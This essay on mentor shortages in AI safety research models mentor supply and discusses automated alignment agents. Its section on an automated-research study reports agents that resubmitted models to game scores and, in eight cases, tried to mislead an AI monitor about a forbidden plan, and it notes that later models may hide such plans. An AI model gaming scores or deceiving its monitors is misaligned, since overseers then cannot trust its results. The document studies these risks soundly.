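Abby Hoskin (2023), in an answer to *What's causing mentorship bottlenecks?*, attributed the bottlenecks to the youth of the field, saying that few people were well established in AI safety and many wanted to enter it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had about 300 full-time-equivalent staff in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. So roughly half of the 2025 workforce, or more if some people left, had joined within three years.

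Fast growth alone makes mentors scarce. If a field doubles every three years, everyone joins as a beginner, nobody leaves, and it takes five years to become a good mentor, then only 1 / 2^(5/3) of the people in it, about 31%, have been there long enough. In a field that grows by 5% a year, the share is 1 / 1.05^5, or about 78%. Alignment research has more potential mentors than the 31% figure suggests because some people arrive with years of experience from universities or software companies, but it would be short of mentors even without coding agents. According to MATS Research, agents make the shortage worse by raising the standard newcomers have to meet.

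The number of mentors has also grown. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 20 mentors for 63 fellows. It now has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows in each cohort. The two counts may define a mentor differently, since several people can run a group together, but MATS has clearly found many more people willing to mentor for a few months. The shortage of mentors may be worse among employers, who have to supervise a junior for years.

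It is unclear how many of these mentors are former fellows. MATS's analysis of its alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 covers employers, publications and funding, but not mentoring. Most respondents worked in AI safety and so could become mentors, though successful alumni were probably more likely to respond.

Alex Cloud was a fellow in summer 2024 in Team Shard, the MATS group run by Alex Turner, and became Turner's co-mentor at the start of the next round. Someone who goes from fellow to mentor within months probably arrived with most of the necessary skill. Fellows who arrive with less need more practice before they can mentor.

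### What a mentor needs to have learned

Turner meets each fellow for about 45 minutes a week and has a weekly lunch with the whole team, which he considers a large time commitment by MATS standards. In a meeting that short, a mentor has to work out what went wrong from the fellow's description, usually without having run the code.

A mentor can spot a fellow's mistakes partly because she has made the same ones. If a fellow reports that a lie-detecting probe works perfectly even at the model's first layer, a mentor who once built a dataset in which every lie began with the same phrase will ask to see the prompts.

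A mentor also needs to know how long things take. Two days is a normal time to spend getting activations out of an unfamiliar model, but a fellow who has spent two days choosing between neighbouring layers probably needs to stop. If the mentor notices this a week late, a ten-week fellowship loses a tenth of its time. Some of this knowledge is going out of date. How long a person takes to write a training script matters less when an agent writes it in minutes, so a young mentor who has always used agents may plan such projects better than an older one.

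The skill of telling a minor anomaly from an important one is harder to replace. If a probe's score moves from 0.93 to 0.92 when a fellow reruns the script, the cause is usually a different random seed. A score that stays exactly the same after the fellow changes the training data is more worrying, because the script may still be loading the old file. A fellow who reads only an agent's summary may not notice either result, and won't learn to tell them apart.

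Mentors also need practice at explaining. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. The mentors who gave less value generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. Starter tasks gave juniors some early practice at explaining, because whoever had reproduced a paper last year was the obvious person to help this year's newcomer with it. Seniors also get less practice when juniors bring them fewer questions.

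Fellows value mentors partly for their ability to demonstrate the work. One former fellow, in a testimonial on Turner's page, credits Cloud with teaching them to design, code and run experiments efficiently. Turner chose the testimonials to attract applicants, so they show what a good mentor does but not how common good mentors are. Still, someone who has only read the results of experiments would find it hard to teach these skills.

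### A decline that takes four years to appear

The following example uses invented numbers to show how slowly a loss of training would affect the supply of mentors. A field has 100 mentors and 300 fellows a year. Each year 10% of the mentors leave, and 10% of each year's fellows become mentors four years after admission. The number of mentors changes according to

mentors next year = 0.9 × mentors this year + new mentors

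With 30 new mentors a year, the number of mentors rises towards 300, the level at which 30 also leave each year. Suppose that fellows admitted from today onwards do so little hands-on work that only 3% become mentors. For the first four years, 30 mentors still join each year, because the field has already trained them. From the fifth year, only nine join each year.

| End of year | Mentors if 10% of fellows go on to mentor | Mentors if the rate falls to 3% for new fellows |
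|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 169 | 169 |
| 5 | 182 | 161 |
| 10 | 230 | 132 |
| 20 | 276 | 105 |
| Long run | 300 | 90 |

The number of mentors would grow by 69% in four years, so anyone counting them would conclude that training was going well. The problem takes years to show up in that number, and the repair is just as slow. If programmes notice the fall at the end of year 5 and immediately restore the old kind of training, the first properly trained mentors arrive in year 10. By then the number has dropped to about 137, and it doesn't return to its year 4 level until about year 11.

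The result depends heavily on the 3%, which nobody has measured. At 5.6%, the number of mentors would stay at 169 after year four instead of falling. Recruiting ten experienced people a year from universities or industry would raise the long-run number from 90 to 190, though those employers are also handing routine work to agents.

The example may also understate the decline, because it assumes that programmes still admit 300 fellows a year when there are fewer mentors to teach them. Suppose instead that each mentor always takes three fellows a year. A mentor who has a 10% chance of leaving each year stays for ten years on average and trains 30 fellows. Those 30 include three future mentors if 10% of fellows become mentors, but only 0.9 on average if 3% do. At 3%, each generation of mentors is therefore smaller than the last, much as knowledge shrinks from one generation to the next in Ide's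 model, and the number of mentors falls below 90 and keeps falling.

### Freed hours and AI tutors

Agents save senior researchers time, and some of it could go to mentoring. Turner's meetings take about 45 minutes a week per fellow over ten weeks, so a mentor who saved two hours a week could meet two more fellows. MATS already uses language models to spare its mentors some work. In 2026 the models screened and graded applications, and only about 600 of the 2,200 applicants reached the stage where mentors' groups reviewed them.

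But researchers can spend the time that agents save them on anything, and each hour of mentoring displaces more research as agents improve. Coding agents were already in wide use at AI companies by late 2025, yet the organisations that MATS Research interviewed then still lacked people who could supervise. Researchers are more likely to spend the saved time mentoring if their employer treats teaching as part of the job, as Russinovich and Hanselman propose.

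AI could also do some of the teaching. A newcomer no longer needs a senior researcher to explain a software library, and in the Turkish school experiment, a tutor that gave hints did no measurable harm to learning. AI's advice about what to try next is less dependable. In Anthropic's test of research judgment, Claude's suggestions tended to help only when the researcher had gone off course, and fellows often can't tell whether they have without a good mentor.

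An AI tutor also can't yet vouch for anyone. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 21 respondents listed a mentor's reference among the ways the programme had helped them, and employers told MATS Research that they learn more from such an endorsement than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

Building a tutor that could judge alignment research would itself take expert time. In his essay series on solving the alignment problem, Joe Carlsmith lists data scarcity as one reason that automating alignment research could fail. The field is young, so it has few examples of good work to train an AI on and few experts who can give feedback. Losing future experts would make this scarcity worse.

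### Automated alignment researchers

If AI did most alignment research, the field would need fewer human researchers and so fewer mentors. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the largest test so far of AI doing alignment research. Chen did the work as an Anthropic fellow, so it is also an example of what a newcomer's project can now look like.

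Chen and colleagues chose ten known failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a literature survey, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their results and built on each other's methods.

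For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent can't score well by improving only the easy benchmarks.

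According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of seven failures. The best agent method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

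The comparison favours the agents in several ways. Each person submitted one idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. Chen and colleagues say that it isn't a direct comparison and that the strongest alignment researchers might have done better. Anthropic's summary gives 85% for the agents on deception and 20% for the human proposals, but the 20% is an average over six people. The agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal.

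The agents also had to be monitored for cheating. A second monitor found it in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these methods became a reported result. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

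Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures. The second change matters more, because an agent can search for a fix only after someone has built a test for the problem. New or rare failures have no benchmark, and existing benchmarks need updating as models improve. The study's training runs also took only half an hour, so a bad idea wasted little time. This may explain why starting from an experienced researcher's idea didn't help. Choosing good ideas matters more when a test takes weeks, and Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to appear only when agents work for days.

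They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. That would reduce the demand for Iterators, whose work is closest to what these agents did. The field would still need people who can build a dataset and write an evaluation, the two starter tasks that agents have so far done worst. If the field ends up needing half as many researchers, it might need only 150 mentors in the invented example instead of 300, but a long-run supply of 90 would still be too small.

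### If AI progress is fast

Some people would object that the example is set too far in the future. If AI systems can do alignment research as well as the best humans within five years, people who start learning now will become mentors too late to matter.

Most of the reasoning comes from an essay by Carlsmith, who worries about a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI systems. If making them safe still depends on humans, who are "slow, and scarce", he thinks there won't be enough time to do it. He therefore wants people to aim first for an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at the level of top human experts. His view implies that a senior researcher's hour is better spent automating alignment research than training someone who will be ready to mentor in 2030, though he doesn't draw that conclusion himself.

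Whether the conclusion follows depends on how likely fast progress is and how much training returns. Let p be the chance that such an AI arrives before today's fellows can mentor, and suppose that their training is then worth nothing. An hour of research now is worth 1 in either case. An hour of training is worth g if progress is slower. Training is the better use of the hour if

g × (1 − p) > 1

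If g is 3, training is the better use of a mentor's hour as long as p, the probability of fast progress, is below two-thirds. A mentor who thinks fast progress is slightly more likely than not should therefore still train people. At p = 0.8, an hour of training is worth only 0.6 hours of research, so she should do the research. The threshold is lower if research done now is worth more when time is short. These numbers are invented, and the disagreement is over p and g, for which nobody has good estimates.

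The assumption that training has no value in the fast case is too pessimistic, because fellows can be useful long before they can mentor. For example, a fellow might be able to spot a mislabelled dataset after six months. Carlsmith also expects that people may still need to check AI research after AI reaches the level of top experts. They could let the work run ahead and step in only when they find a problem, but they would need to be able to recognise one.

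### People who can judge AI-produced alignment work

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why such checking would be difficult. They argue that even if the AI agents are not trying to sabotage anything, automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, because much of alignment research consists of tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

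One such task is deciding what a test result implies about a model's behaviour in the real world. Another is combining many results into one estimate of risk. Suppose that ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if a model is honest as if it is secretly pursuing its own goals, and that both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of honesty become 2^10 to 1, and the chance that the model is deceptive is about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption about how models work, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the odds near 2 to 1 and the chance of deception near 33%.

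Human research has this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with agents. Agents that share the same training are likely to share blind spots. Training on human approval also removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. The volume alone is a difficulty, since spending half an hour on each of the 1,601 short papers in Chen and colleagues' study would take one person 20 full working weeks.

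This is a good argument for having people who can judge research, but a weaker one for starter tasks. Bowkis and colleagues think choosing and training better human judges would help but probably not be enough, because human judgment is too limited for the hardest questions. They are more hopeful about breaking hard judgments into easier ones, or training AI on easier tasks and working out when the skill carries over to harder ones. If they are right, even a field of well-trained mentors could approve a dangerous model.

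But both approaches first need human experts. One way to test a method for supervising AI is to give non-experts a task that an expert can grade, and see whether the method helps them reach the expert's answer. In the early stages of automation, people would also make most of the important judgments themselves, including whether there is enough evidence to release a model, and some of today's fellows will be among them.

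Their training would have to change, though, because agents make mistakes that people rarely do. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. Somebody who learned from their own bugs might check the labels and the code without thinking about the file name. Reproducing a paper by hand teaches newcomers to be suspicious of data, but they also need to review a lot of agents' work to learn where else to look.
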